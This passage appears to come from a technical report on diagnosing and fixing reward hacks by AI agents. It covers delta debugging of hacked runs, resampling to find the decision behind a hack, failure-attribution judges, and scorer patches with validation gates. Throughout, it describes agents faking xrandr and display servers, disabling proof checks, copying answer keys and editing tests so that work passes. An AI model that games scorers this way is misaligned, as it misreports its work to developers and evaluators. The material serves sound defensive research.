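The evaluator first confirms, as controls, that replaying the complete run earns the score again and that an empty run does not. Delta debugging then splits the run into two groups of actions and replays each group alone. If a group earns the score, the procedure discards everything else. If none does, it replays the run with one group left out at a time. If that fails too, it makes the groups smaller. The table lists every replay and omits combinations already tested.

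| Replay | Actions kept | Score earned | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | No | |
| 2 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | No | Split into pairs |
| 3 | 1, 2 | No | |
| 4 | 3, 4 | No | |
| 5 | 5, 6 | No | |
| 6 | 7, 8 | No | Leave out one pair at a time |
| 7 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | Yes | Discard 1 and 2 |
| 8 | 3, 4, 7, 8 | No | |
| 9 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | Yes | Discard 7 and 8, split into single actions |
| 10 | 3 | No | |
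| 11 | 4 | No | |
| 12 | 5 | No | |
| 13 | 6 | No | Leave out one action at a time |
| 14 | 4, 5, 6 | No | |
| 15 | 3, 5, 6 | Yes | Discard 4 |
| 16 | 3, 6 | Yes | Discard 5 |

Neither action 3 nor action 6 earned the score alone, so the procedure stops. The result is 1-minimal, which means removing any single action loses the score.

A 1-minimal set is not always the smallest one. Suppose an agent toggles a setting off and later toggles it back on, and the exploit works only while the setting is on. Deleting either action leaves the setting off, so both seem necessary, but the exploit would still work if both were deleted together. Delta debugging finds this only if it happens to delete both at once. To guarantee the smallest set, an evaluator would have to rule out every smaller combination. Eight actions have only 256 combinations, but the number doubles with each additional action.

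For a run this short, deleting one action at a time, and restoring it if the score disappears, would reach the same pair in eight replays, fewer than delta debugging needs. Delta debugging is more useful for long runs. If both necessary actions are in the same half of a 128-action run, it can discard the 64 actions in the other half after one or two replays.

An evaluator can reduce the number of replays further by using the structure of the run. *TRIM* (Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues, 2026) shortens code changes that agents have written. It groups the edits made between consecutive test runs, tries removing whole groups, and then does the same with files and single edits. It needed about half as many validation runs as delta debugging. In one repair of the Linux kernel, an agent changed 21 lines when three were enough. The changes it shortened were honest repairs, but the same grouping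 would probably suit hacked runs, where an agent often makes several related changes before checking whether they worked.

Asking the agent to do the reduction is less reliable. When Mathai and colleagues had agents shorten their own code changes, between 3.8% and 44.9% of the results either lost the original behaviour or were longer than before.

### What the reduced run has to reproduce

A reduced run can pass for a different reason from the original. For example, deleting an action may leave a damaged output file, and a scorer that treats a crash as a success will still pass the run. The evaluator would then isolate a flaw that the agent never used. This danger is realistic because, in the exploit episodes that Zheng and colleagues labelled, 34 of the most common transitions led from tampering or an undeclared input to a scorer that accepted a failure as a pass.

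Wang, Ge and colleagues faced the same problem with ordinary failed runs. They accepted a shortened run only if it failed exactly the same tests as the full one. In one example, the full run had 103 steps and failed 14 tests. They used an LLM to propose which steps to keep, and it suggested 8 steps, then 12. Both shortened runs failed, but each reproduced only 5 of the 14 test failures, so the researchers rejected them. A different set of 12 steps reproduced all 14.

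A list of test results is less informative for a reward hack. If the hacked run passed every test, then any other exploit that passes every test produces the same list. The evaluator therefore also has to record how the scorer reached its result. A reduced run should meet four conditions:

- The exploitable scorer gives the same score and the same result on each check.
- The strict scorer still rejects the run, if it rejected the original.
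- The scorer reads the same falsified evidence as before.
- The falsified evidence comes from one of the actions that the evaluator kept.

For the invented run on task 1219, the evaluator could log which program ran when the scorer called xrandr and check that it was the script from action 3. If the three resolutions came from anywhere else, the reduction is wrong even though the score is unchanged.

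### Redundant exploits

Zhong and colleagues present the three exploits of task 1219 as separate ways to pass, and don't report a run that used all of them. Suppose an agent did use all three, in case one failed. It builds the fake packages in actions 2 and 3, starts the fake display server in actions 5 and 6, and installs the fake xrandr in action 8. If each exploit is enough by itself, the run still passes when any one action is deleted. An evaluator who only deleted actions one at a time from the full run would conclude that none of them mattered.

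Delta debugging avoids this mistake because it doesn't restore the actions it has discarded. Once two exploits are gone, the score depends on the third, so the procedure keeps it. The resulting slice is correct but incomplete, because it contains only one exploit, and which one depends on the order of the replays. A slice also differs from a decisive step set. Action 8 alone would be a slice of this run, but stopping the hack would require deleting at least one action from each of the three exploits.

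To find the other slices, the evaluator can delete the first one from the full run and replay what remains. If the run still earns the score, the remainder contains another exploit, which the evaluator reduces in the same way. In this example, the score disappears only after the third slice is deleted. The method can miss an exploit that shares an action with one already found. If every exploit relied on a folder created in action 1, deleting that action along with the rest of the first slice would disable all of them. Deleting one action of the slice at a time and searching each remainder separately is safer but takes many more replays.

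Runs with two exploits that would each have earned the score may be fairly common. Zheng and colleagues found more than one independent exploit episode in 80 of their 314 runs, or about a quarter. Some of those episodes failed, so fewer than 80 runs contain two successful exploits.

Several exploits in the same run can all be necessary. If the fake packages satisfied one check and the fake xrandr satisfied another, the score would depend on both, and both would belong to the same slice.

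### Actions that only enable others

Some actions, such as creating a folder or installing a compiler, earn nothing themselves but make a later action possible. Replay usually identifies them, because the later action fails without them. They belong in the slice even if they are legitimate.

In *TrajEvolve*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) use these dependencies to find unnecessary steps in successful runs in a simulated household and a simulated shop. When they delete a step, they also delete every later step that this makes impossible. If the task still succeeds, a single replay has shown that the whole group was unnecessary.

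They also point out that a step may be unnecessary even if the replay fails without it. In their example, an agent goes to a cabinet, opens it, makes a pointless trip to the bathroom, returns to the cabinet and takes some clothes. If the evaluator deletes only the return, the agent is in the wrong room and can't take the clothes. Once the evaluator deletes the trip to the bathroom, it can delete the return too. An evaluator should therefore test the kept actions again after each successful deletion.

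Actions that only gather information are much harder to handle. Suppose an agent reads the answer key in action 2 and types the answers into its submission in action 6. The recorded action 6 already contains the answers, so deleting action 2 doesn't change the score. The slice then contains only action 6, with no sign of where the answers came from, because they passed through the model's context and left no trace on the machine. Wen and colleagues exclude such steps from replay for the same reason and label them all necessary by default.

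This limitation could affect the 529 Terminal Wrench runs in which the agent read the scorer's code or the answer key. If the copied answers are correct, the strict scorer accepts them too, so the two-scorer criterion also misses the hack. An evaluator can partly compensate by checking whether the kept actions write text that the agent saw earlier in the run. A match with a hidden file is strong evidence of copying. But to test whether the agent needed the information, the evaluator has to hide it and let the agent decide again.

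If the agent copied the answer file with a command instead of typing out its contents, the replay would need that command, so the slice would include it. Two runs that cheat in essentially the same way can therefore have very different slices.

### Flaky replays and hidden state

Delta debugging assumes that a set of actions either always earns the score or never does. Exploits that depend on timing often break this assumption. Suppose the invented exploit on task 1219 worked in only 80% of replays. Four of the 16 replays in the table have to succeed, and the chance that all four succeed on the first try is about 41%. If one of them fails, the reduction usually requires extra replays or leaves an unnecessary action in the slice.

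A lucky pass does more harm, because the procedure then discards actions that the exploit needs. If each of the 12 failing sets had a 5% chance of passing by luck, there would be a 46% chance of at least one false success. Repeating each replay and accepting any pass would raise that chance. A better test compares how often the reduced run and the full run earn the score.

Valle and colleagues take this approach with an elevator controller and a mobile robot. They run each shortened input several times and compare its failures statistically with those of the original. Doing this for every candidate would take very long, so their faster versions provisionally accept promising reductions and run the full comparison only when necessary. The shortened inputs often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, because the deleted parts had added randomness. Shortening a hacked run could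 have the same effect, since background processes and network delays would have fewer chances to interfere with the replay.

Sometimes replaying the complete run doesn't reproduce its score because the exploit relied on something outside the recorded actions. A website may have changed, or an earlier run may have left a file behind. The agent in the SkillsBench task used a management service that was part of the sandbox but not in any of the task's files, so an evaluator who rebuilt the task elsewhere from those files might not have it. The two controls catch many of these problems. If the full run fails, something is missing from the replay, and if the empty run passes, either the environment isn't clean or the scorer rewards doing nothing.

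An exploit can also take effect after the agent's last action. Zheng and colleagues describe a task in which the agent had to write a program to plan a two-legged robot's movements. When the scorer ran the program, the program changed the scorer's model of the robot so that the parts weighed almost nothing. The agent had edited only its own file, so a slice would contain little more than those edits. To learn anything useful, the evaluator would also have to reduce the file itself, by deleting functions or lines instead of whole actions. The edit history also helps reveal the exploit, because one revision did nothing for the robot's movements but helped the program find the model it was going to alter.

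### How short the slices are

Wang, Ge and colleagues made the best measurements of how far agent runs can be shortened, but they studied ordinary successes and failures. They used about 300 software repair tasks, each with one successful and one failed run by the same agent. An LLM proposed which steps to keep, and they checked each proposal by replaying it.

| | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
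| Runs tested | 298 | 299 |
| Median steps in the full run | 129 | 127 |
| Median steps after reduction | 8 | 4 |
| Median compression | 14.4 times | 28.2 times |
| Runs with an accepted reduction | 78.9% | 87.6% |

A step here is a single message, which may be the task description, a turn by the model or the result of a command, so there are fewer actions than steps. The LLM did not test every possible deletion, and most of the accepted reductions were its first proposal, so some could probably be shorter.

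The figure for successful runs is hard to interpret because the agent continued on its own after the last kept action, and the tests ran only after it stopped. Four steps may therefore have been enough to guide the agent toward a solution, with the agent redoing the rest of the work. Such a set of steps does not meet the definition of a causal slice. The figure for failed runs has the same weakness, although requiring the same tests to fail makes an accidental match less likely. In 5 of the 235 accepted reductions of failed runs, the failure appeared without any edit by the agent.

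The study also shows why it is worth replaying a run instead of only having an LLM read the record. Wang, Ge and colleagues inserted a known fault into successful runs and asked an LLM to find it from the record. In 1,354 runs that failed as a result, the LLM's suggestions included the right kind of fault 98.7% of the time, but it named the exact step only 36.9% of the time. If reading a hacked run is similar, a judge may recognise the type of exploit and still point to the wrong action.

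No published study appears to have measured causal slices on reward hacks. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* deletes actions from hacked runs but measures how a detector responds. Zheng and colleagues replayed 60 recorded exploits to test their monitoring system but did not try to shorten the runs. The system correctly attributed 50 of the exploits to the agent, classed two as mere exposure to a flaw and gave no verdict on eight. It is therefore unknown how many actions a typical reward hack needs, or what share of hacked runs can be reduced at all. The Terminal Wrench data would be a good place to start measuring.

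## Finding the decision that led to the hack

A causal slice shows someone repairing a scorer which actions earned the undeserved score, but those actions may only carry out a decision the agent had already made. In the invented run on SETA task 1219, the slice consisted of writing and installing the fake xrandr (actions 3 and 6). Someone who wants the agent to stop cheating needs to know when it gave up on the real display driver and what it had seen just before that. The fix may be a change to the prompt, the environment or the model, and the slice doesn't show which.

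To find the decision that led to the hack, the evaluator has to restore the run to an earlier point and let the agent decide again, instead of only replaying its recorded actions.

### Causal Agent Replay

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, presents a method for finding the decision that led to the bad outcome in any run that ends badly. In Shah's example, a customer-support agent reads a message with a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The agent made the decision one step before the refund call that did the damage.

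The method treats a run as a structural causal model, in which each variable gets its value from earlier ones through a fixed mechanism. At step k, the agent is in state s_k, which consists of its prompt, its tool descriptions and the full message history. It draws an action a_k from its policy π(· | s_k), which is the model's probability for each possible action in that state. The environment then returns an observation o_k. When the run ends, an outcome function assigns the run a value y between 0 and 1. For reward hacking, y could be 1 for a confirmed hack and 0 otherwise.

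An intervention changes one variable and lets the agent continue from there. Shah defines five interventions, and the questions in the last column show how they apply to a hacked run.

| Intervention | Change at step k | Question it could answer |
|---|---|---|
| do_resample | The agent decides again under the same conditions | Could the run still have ended differently? |
| do_action | The evaluator chooses the action | Would the agent still cheat after installing the real driver? |
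| do_observation | The evaluator replaces the result of an action | Would it cheat if it had not seen the answer key? |
| do_context | The evaluator edits the earlier history | Would it cheat if the prompt had forbidden shortcuts? |
| do_policy | A different model takes over | Would another model cheat from here? |

Replacing an observation can show whether an agent needed an answer key that it had read, which a causal slice can't.

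The agent's choices are partly random, so a single continuation is weak evidence. Shah runs K continuations from each step and calculates the share that end badly, with a confidence interval. The effect of a step is the difference between this share and the outcome of the recorded run. Shah calculates a confidence interval for this difference by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the K results at random many times to see how much the difference varies.

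For hacks, the outcome function should include the strict scorer's result, since an agent that makes the decision again may solve the task honestly. The evaluator should also record which exploit each continuation used, because the agent may drop the fake xrandr and build fake packages instead.

### Why early steps look responsible

Suppose an evaluator takes the eight-action run on task 1219 and runs 50 continuations from each step. Each continuation keeps everything before that step as recorded, and the agent decides that step and all later ones again. The hack rates in this example are invented. Because the recorded run ended in a hack, the effect at each step is 100% minus the hack rate of the continuations from that step.

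| Step decided again | Recorded action | Hack rate | Effect (points) | Interval excludes zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists installed packages | 28% | 72 | Yes |
| 2 | Runs xrandr, finds no display | 30% | 70 | Yes |
| 3 | Writes the fake script | 32% | 68 | Yes |
| 4 | Reads the driver's documentation | 88% | 12 | Yes |
| 5 | Writes a driver configuration | 86% | 14 | Yes |
| 6 | Replaces xrandr with the script | 90% | 10 | Yes |
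| 7 | Checks the fake xrandr | 98% | 2 | No |
| 8 | Writes a summary | 100% | 0 | No |

Step 1 has the largest effect, even though listing packages is harmless. This is because an agent that restarts at step 1 also makes the step 3 decision again, and two thirds of the time it doesn't write the fake script. Any step before an important decision will look important for the same reason, so we can't identify the cause from the size of the effect.

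Shah's solution, the commitment-point rule, selects the latest step whose effect has an interval that excludes zero, which is step 6 in this example. Deciding again at step 6 prevented the hack in 5 of 50 continuations, with an interval of about 2 to 18 percentage points. At step 7 the fake program was already in place, and only one continuation removed it.

The commitment point is the last chance to change the outcome, but it may not be where the agent made its main choice. The hack rate is 32% when the agent has yet to choose step 3, and 88% once it has written the script. Writing the script raised the chance of a hack by 56 points, while installing it added only 8. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measures the importance of reasoning steps this way, using the term "advantage" from reinforcement learning. Someone who wants to change the agent's behaviour should start with step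 3 and the message the agent had just seen, which said there was no display. They could replace that message or edit the prompt, then check whether the 32% falls.

The rule is also sensitive to K. With an ordinary bootstrap, the interval excludes zero once about four continuations avoid the hack, whether the evaluator ran 50 or 500. If 2% of agents undo the exploit at step 7, about ten of 500 continuations would do so, and the commitment point would move to step 7 even though the agent had not changed. An evaluator can avoid this by setting a minimum effect in advance, such as five points.

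Some runs have no meaningful commitment point. If the agent hacks in 99% of continuations even from step 1, no decision within the run made much difference, and the evaluator should look for the cause in the model, the prompt or the task.

### Steps that are necessary but change nothing

Resampling and replay can disagree about the same action. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* gives the example of a strong model that evaluates a logical expression and reaches the right answer from any point in its reasoning. A step that works out part of the expression is logically necessary, but its advantage is zero because the model would have done that work anyway. Likewise, if an agent always installs a fake program once it has written one, the installation belongs in the causal slice but has zero advantage.

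*Thought Anchors* (2025) points out that a redrawn step that closely resembles the original gives little information about the original's importance, so its measure uses only redraws that differ in meaning. *Thought Branches* (2025) adds that the content of a removed step can reappear later, so its measure also requires that the content stay absent for the rest of the reasoning. Both papers study model reasoning, but the same problems could easily arise in a hacked run. For example, an agent that doesn't write the fake script at step 3 may write it at step 5, and the hack rate would then barely change even though the exploit depends on the script.

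### Two steps that matter only together

If the score on task 1219 depended on both the fake packages and the fake xrandr, the hack would need two decisions, and testing them one at a time would give each too much or too little credit. Shah handles such cases with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. The evaluator fixes some steps to their recorded actions, lets the agent choose the rest, and measures the hack rate. A step's Shapley value is how much fixing it raises that rate, averaged over every order in which the steps could be fixed.

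Shah tested the method on an artificial model in which the outcome is bad only if steps 0 and 1 both go wrong. The expected total is 1 − q² = 0.91, where q is the chance that a redrawn step goes wrong, so q must be 0.3. The probability of a bad outcome is 0.09 if neither step is held, 0.3 if one is, and 1 if both are. Holding the first step therefore adds 0.21, and holding the second adds 0.70, whichever step comes first. Averaged over the two orders, each step contributes 0.455, and the two contributions add up to 0.91.

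Shah's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for the first two steps and about zero for an irrelevant third, for a total of 0.909. Resampling one step at a time gives effects of 0.91 and 0.70, which add up to 1.61 because resampling step 0 also redraws step 1.

This confirms that the estimator works when the steps are independent, but steps in real runs often depend on each other. If we hold action 6 fixed while the agent decides action 3 again, action 6 could try to install a script that no longer exists, and we would learn nothing about the agent's decision from the failure. The method also requires many continuations. Shah samples orders at random and measures the hack rate afresh each time, because reusing earlier results would make the estimates look more certain than they are. For the eight-action run, 100 orders with 10 continuations per measurement would take 9,000 continuations, compared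 with 400 for the table above.

### ReplayRCA and the placebo

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests an LLM's diagnosis of a failed run by checking whether the LLM can correct the run. The runs take place in a simulated back office of an online retailer, where agents issue refunds, handle recalls and adjust stock. The LLM reads a failed run and names one step and one action to replace it. The researchers restore the environment to the moment before that step, carry out the replacement, and let the original agent continue from there five times.

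An agent may succeed on a second try without any help. Canale and Soulis therefore also run a placebo, in which they replay the agent's original action and again let it continue five times. The score, called causal repair, is the success rate with the new action minus the success rate with the placebo. When they replayed the original action at randomly chosen steps, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time, so without the placebo, a diagnosis with no content would have received that much credit.

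The evaluation tested 13 models on 62 failures that the agents repeated reliably. Grok 4.7 had the highest causal repair, at 51.3 points (95% interval 40 to 63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, at 32.3. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking is weak evidence that any model is better than another. There were five failures that no model repaired, perhaps because some contained several independent mistakes.

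In one 44-step run, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email at step 43. Seven models rewrote the email, and the agent then succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one of five for the placebo. Another model changed a refund at step 42, and the agent then succeeded in none of the five continuations, compared with three of five for the placebo, a causal repair of −60 points. The placebo at step 42 presumably did better than the one at step 43 because it left the agent free to write the email again. But with only five continuations for each, chance could explain much of that difference.

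Causal repair measures whether a correction works, but a correction can work without being made where the trouble began. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that doesn't read the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Making it read the policy and correcting the payment are both valid repairs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes the decisive step, whose correction would have avoided the failure, from the origin, the earliest deviation that led to it.

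A model that can tell where a finished run went wrong also may not be able to stop the mistake as it happens. Canale and Soulis had some of the models supervise the same runs live, with one chance to replace an irreversible action before the agent carried it out. GPT-6.1 Sol's repair fell from 45.2 points when it reviewed runs afterward to 30.6 when it supervised them live. The other three models tested in both roles showed no significant difference.

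All of these failures were honest mistakes. To use the protocol on reward hacks, an evaluator would have to count a continuation as repaired only if the agent completed the task honestly. Otherwise, a replacement action that led the agent to a more reliable exploit would count as a repair.

### The case for executed counterfactuals

Many published explanations of agent failures are labels that a person or an LLM chose after reading the finished run. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that such a label can't distinguish a cause from something that merely occurred in the same run. It proposes that anyone who attributes an agent's behaviour to its history should report two things.

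To test whether part of a run's history caused the behaviour, researchers restore the run to an intermediate state, change only the suspected part, and let the same agent continue. They might repair an earlier error, attribute the same text to a different source, substitute neutral text of the same length, or insert a controlled error. They can skip this intervention for individual cases if they use an estimator that others have validated against such interventions.

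In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten games of Wordle in a row, with a memory of earlier games and an opportunity to find the hidden solution. Once a model had cheated, it was much more likely to cheat again. Its memory of cheating may have encouraged it, or the models that cheated may have been the ones that had discovered how. Replacing the memory of cheating with neutral text of equal length, and leaving everything else unchanged, would help separate the two explanations.

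Researchers should also report a replay certificate, which measures how closely a restored run matches the original when nobody has edited anything. Pakhomov and Nijkamp show why this matters with 24 saved states from an environment where tool calls sometimes fail at random. They restored five copies of each state and continued them with a fixed script. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when 5% of calls failed, and in 20 when 20% failed. The saved states left out the position of the random-number generator, and restoring it as well removed every difference.

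An evaluator who compared restored copies only with each other would have missed the problem. The problem may not always matter, since the final score never changed in this experiment. But the script retried failed calls until they worked, whereas an agent that sees an unexpected failure might well decide to cheat.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that *Causal Agent Replay* reports no measured agreement rate and that its validation consists of two synthetic models. *ReplayRCA* comes closer to the standard because it repeats every recorded action and checks that each observation matches the recorded one byte for byte before it intervenes.

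The proposed test edits the history but keeps the environment fixed, so it measures only the effect of what the agent sees. If the agent has already replaced xrandr, removing that action from the history leaves the fake program on the machine. To measure the full effect of the replacement, the evaluator has to go back to a point before it happened.

Testing is also harder when a provider hosts the model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a hosted model, and none of the four comparable responses matched the original. A server they controlled reproduced all 34 responses. Shah's method compares rates, so it doesn't require identical responses, but it still requires the same model. A provider may update the model between the original run and the test, so the evaluator should run the unedited control at the same time as the edited version.

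### Judges that name the step from the text

Asking an LLM to read the run and name the step takes far less compute. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. The best method identified the agent in 53.5% of cases but the step in only 14.2%. Newer results are much better, though Shah still cites the 14% as the state of the art.

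| Method | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Always name the first or last step, whichever does better | 16% | 12% |
| Five current models, asked directly | 43–52% | 25–39% |
| CORRECT with DuoTrace | 59% | 31% |

The figures for current models come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The short runs average 9 steps and the long ones 29. The percentages for long runs are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests a test set of 28 long runs, so the best and worst models may differ by only four runs. DuoTrace, from *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), selects the most unusual steps and passes them with their context to an LLM-based method such as CORRECT. The combination was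 right in 50.0% of all 184 runs.

A model's internal activations may also contain information that is missing from its answers. Zheng, Wu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of seven small open models. For Qwen 7B on short runs, the classifier found the right step 48% of the time, compared with at most 14% when the researchers asked the model.

Step accuracy can be misleading, as Naagarajan and Streif (2026) show in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, the source of the table's first row. On three sets of customer-service runs, a rule that always names the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. Most of these agents had given up, and the labelling convention marked the point where they did. In a larger set of 596 failures, replay could confirm a decisive step in only 11.1%, and on failures with a confirmed step, the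 last-step rule did little better than chance. *Who&When Pro* avoids disputed labels by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then inserting an error. This produced 12,326 failures with a known cause, though an inserted error may be easier or harder to spot than a natural one.

None of these scores measures how well a judge finds a commitment point. Who&When's decisive step is the earliest step whose correction would have changed the outcome, while Shah's rule selects the latest step at which a new decision still helps. Applying both definitions without error could therefore give different steps for the same run. Shah also reports no result for *Causal Agent Replay* on Who&When, so the 14% doesn't show that resampling is more accurate.

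### What resampling costs

Resampling takes far more computing than reading a transcript. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, used a light version to train a software agent, restoring up to four decision points per run and trying one alternative at each. This still increased training from 188 to 321 GPU-hours, on tasks they had filtered for consistent behaviour. One alternative per step can give a useful training signal on average, but it is far too little to explain an individual run.

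The method also requires actions that the evaluator can safely repeat. Shah excludes real tools with side effects and uses simulated ones. Most scorers run in a sandbox, which makes this easier, but the evaluator can't restore the state from before an agent sent an email or changed an outside website.

No published study appears to have located commitment points in reward hacks. Shah's numerical checks use artificial models. Canale and Soulis study ordinary failures by small models, and estimate that continuing runs with a frontier model would take 10 to 100 times as much compute per intervention.

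An evaluator can run fewer continuations by searching in stages. Running 50 continuations from every step of a 100-step run takes 5,000 continuations. Testing every tenth step first, and then each step in the interval where the hack rate rises most, takes about 1,000. An LLM judge can suggest further steps to test. The coarse search may miss a rise and fall in the hack rate between two tested steps, for instance if the agent starts to build an exploit and then abandons it.

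## Patching a scorer without rejecting honest work

An evaluator who knows which actions earned an undeserved score can change the scorer so that those actions no longer work. Doing this without also rejecting honest solutions is harder. A scorer that fails every submission blocks every exploit, so the evidence for a patch has to show both that it stops the exploit and that honest solutions still pass.

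### Three kinds of repair

A patch can reject the observed exploit, check the property the task asks for, or move the trust boundary so that the agent can't reach the scorer or the evidence the scorer uses. The table sketches a patch of each kind for SETA task 1219. None of these is a published repair.

| Repair | Patch for task 1219 | What stays open | Honest work at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the observed exploit | Compare xrandr with a genuine copy | The fake packages and the fake process | A different but genuine version of xrandr |
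| Check the intended property | Have a browser draw a page at each resolution and examine the screenshots | Replacing the browser or the screenshot program | A working display that this browser can't use |
| Move the trust boundary | Copy the driver configuration and startup script to a fresh container with genuine programs | Anything the scorer still doesn't check | A display that the agent started by hand, without saving a script |

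Rejecting an observed exploit is quick, and it is appropriate when the forbidden action has no honest use or when a benchmark needs a temporary fix. In the Lean task described earlier, a patch could reject any submission that contains the setting that turns off proof checking. Zheng and colleagues argue that this treats only one symptom, because it doesn't settle what else the agent's files may change in the scorer.

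When a scorer's tests are too weak, a suitable patch is to check the intended property directly. Weak tests let through the hollow implementations that make up most of the Terminal Wrench hacks. In one task from that audit, the agent had to fix a script that clones disk images. It replaced the script with a command that gives the original file a second name, and it passed because the scorer checked only that the "copy" existed and matched the original. A direct check would change the copy and see whether the original changed too. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long coding projects, includes similar checks. Its scorer for a Lua interpreter runs some programs that must stop with an error, so an interpreter that lets every program finish can't pass.

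Moving the trust boundary is appropriate when the scorer relies on files or programs that the agent can change. Bercovich and colleagues found that agents had replaced or altered system programs in 428 of the 3,632 hacked runs. Task 1219 needs both a screenshot test to check whether a browser can draw anything and a new boundary to prevent the agent from faking the screenshots.

Some tasks can't be fixed with any of these repairs. Zhong and colleagues describe one that requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. Inside a container, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion, so the developer has to redesign the environment or drop the task.

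### Separating the scorer from the agent

Zeng and colleagues automated the move to a separate scorer for tasks that come with a reference solution. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Run the reference solution in a disposable container and compare the files there with those in an untouched copy.
2. Combine the changed paths with the paths that the tests mention, and remove temporary files and installed dependencies. The result is the output list, which determines what the scorer receives.
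3. Build the scoring container from the untouched image, add the scorer's code, and copy in only the files on the output list.
4. Have a model attempt the converted task with the reference solution as a guide, and leave the task out if it can't pass.
5. Narrow the output list as attacks reveal files that the scorer doesn't need.

The scoring container has to be created from the untouched image. The container that ran the reference solution already holds a correct answer, so an agent that submitted nothing might pass there.

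The first output list is deliberately broad and usually includes the whole working directory. In a task to fix a bug in the astronomy library Astropy, the agent's edited tests were therefore copied into the new container, where they replaced the genuine ones. The patch cut the list to the one source file the agent had to fix and added tests that the agent couldn't edit. When Zeng and colleagues kept the list fixed and repaired only the scorer's code, source-aware attacks succeeded 86.6% of the time, compared with 63.1% when the list was narrowed too.

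An output list should contain what the task asks the agent to produce. If it also includes an interpreter, a library or a package folder, the scorer will run the agent's version of it. But every file the tests read from the agent's work must stay on the list, or honest solutions will score zero.

Task 1219 is hard to score in a separate container because part of what the agent produces is a running display server. According to the documentation for Harbor, a framework for running agent tasks, a separate scorer receives only copied files, not running processes. The scorer would have to start the display from the agent's configuration and startup script. The instruction would have to tell agents to save both, or an honest agent could configure the display correctly and still fail. If installing the driver is part of what the task measures, the scoring container should also start without the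 driver and run the agent's installation script.

Many scorers must run the agent's code to score it, so they must stay separate from that code even inside the new container. *Multi-step SWE* rebuilds each program from its source code instead of accepting a finished binary. It runs the program under an account that can't read the expected outputs or write the reward file, and stops the agent's processes before calculating the reward. For KernelBench, Zeng and colleagues also moved the timing into a separate process from the submitted code.

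### What separation cannot stop

The scorer was already isolated in both the Lean task and the billing-records task in which an agent downloaded the hidden answers. In the Lean task, the harmful setting was in the source code the agent was supposed to submit. In the billing task, nothing in the submitted file showed where the answers came from.

Zheng and colleagues estimated how many exploits each of six common protections would have prevented on its own in 178 task packages. A separate scoring environment did best. It would have closed the recorded routes in 82% to 95% of the affected packages for each of four problems: leaked information, tampering with the scorer, undeclared files reaching the scorer, and rewards read from an untrusted source. Hiding the scorer's files until the agent had finished would have achieved most of the same effect on leaks. Running the agent without administrator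 rights would have removed about half of the leaks and half of the tampering. Blocking network access would have removed only about 2%, because most of the recorded exploits were local.

None of the six protections helped when the scorer treated a crash as a pass, or when its tests accepted work that didn't do what the task asked. The estimates are based on recorded exploits rather than new runs, so they don't account for agents that would have found another exploit once the first was blocked.

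Developers therefore need other defences alongside separation. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes combining several during training. The scorer ran each submitted code change in a separate environment, and the developers removed later commits from the repositories so that the model couldn't find the official fix. An LLM judge then examined the submissions that passed, and any it classed as successful hacks received no reward.

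### Three validation gates

In Zeng and colleagues' repair process, one model attacks the scorer and a second, the fixer, proposes a patch. The patch takes effect only if it passes three gates.

The first gate is patch review, in which a model checks the scorer from before and after the patch against the task's instruction. It blocks patches that hide the tests, remove a meaningful check without an adequate replacement, or demand more numerical precision than the benchmark does. It also blocks output lists that would let the agent's files overwrite the scorer's files. A patch may loosen a check that was rejecting honest work.

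The second gate replays known honest solutions, including the reference solution and earlier runs by weaker models, and the patched scorer must accept all of them. The researchers add a run to this collection only after confirming that it still passes and wasn't a hack.

The third gate is a fresh solve, in which a model attempts the task from the original instruction alone, without seeing the scorer's code or the reference solution. This can reveal a requirement missing from the instruction. If the new solution succeeds and can be replayed, it joins the collection for later replays.

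If a patch fails at any gate, the last accepted scorer stays in place and the fixer receives the evidence. When a fresh solve fails, another model may also attempt the task honestly while able to see the scorer's code, but its result is used only for diagnosis. If it passes, the patched scorer probably requires something that an honest agent could not have known.

### A lower attack rate on a worse scorer

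Zeng and colleagues tested what the gates contribute by repeating the repair of 102 Terminal-Bench tasks with some or all of the gates removed. Claude Opus 5, which took no part in the repairs, then made three attempts per task in each condition. The figures are shares of attempts.

| Scorer | Honest solve rate | Blind attack success | Source-aware attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
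| Repaired with all gates | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |
| Without patch review | 93.5% | 13.7% | 66.3% |
| Without replays | 87.6% | 9.5% | 65.7% |
| Without the fresh solve | 91.5% | 9.8% | 73.2% |
| Without any gate | 71.2% | 7.5% | 57.5% |

Of the scorers in the table, those repaired without any gate let the fewest attacks succeed, but they also reject far more honest work. None of the three honest attempts passed on 27 of the 102 tasks, compared with two tasks when all gates were in use and four with the original scorers.

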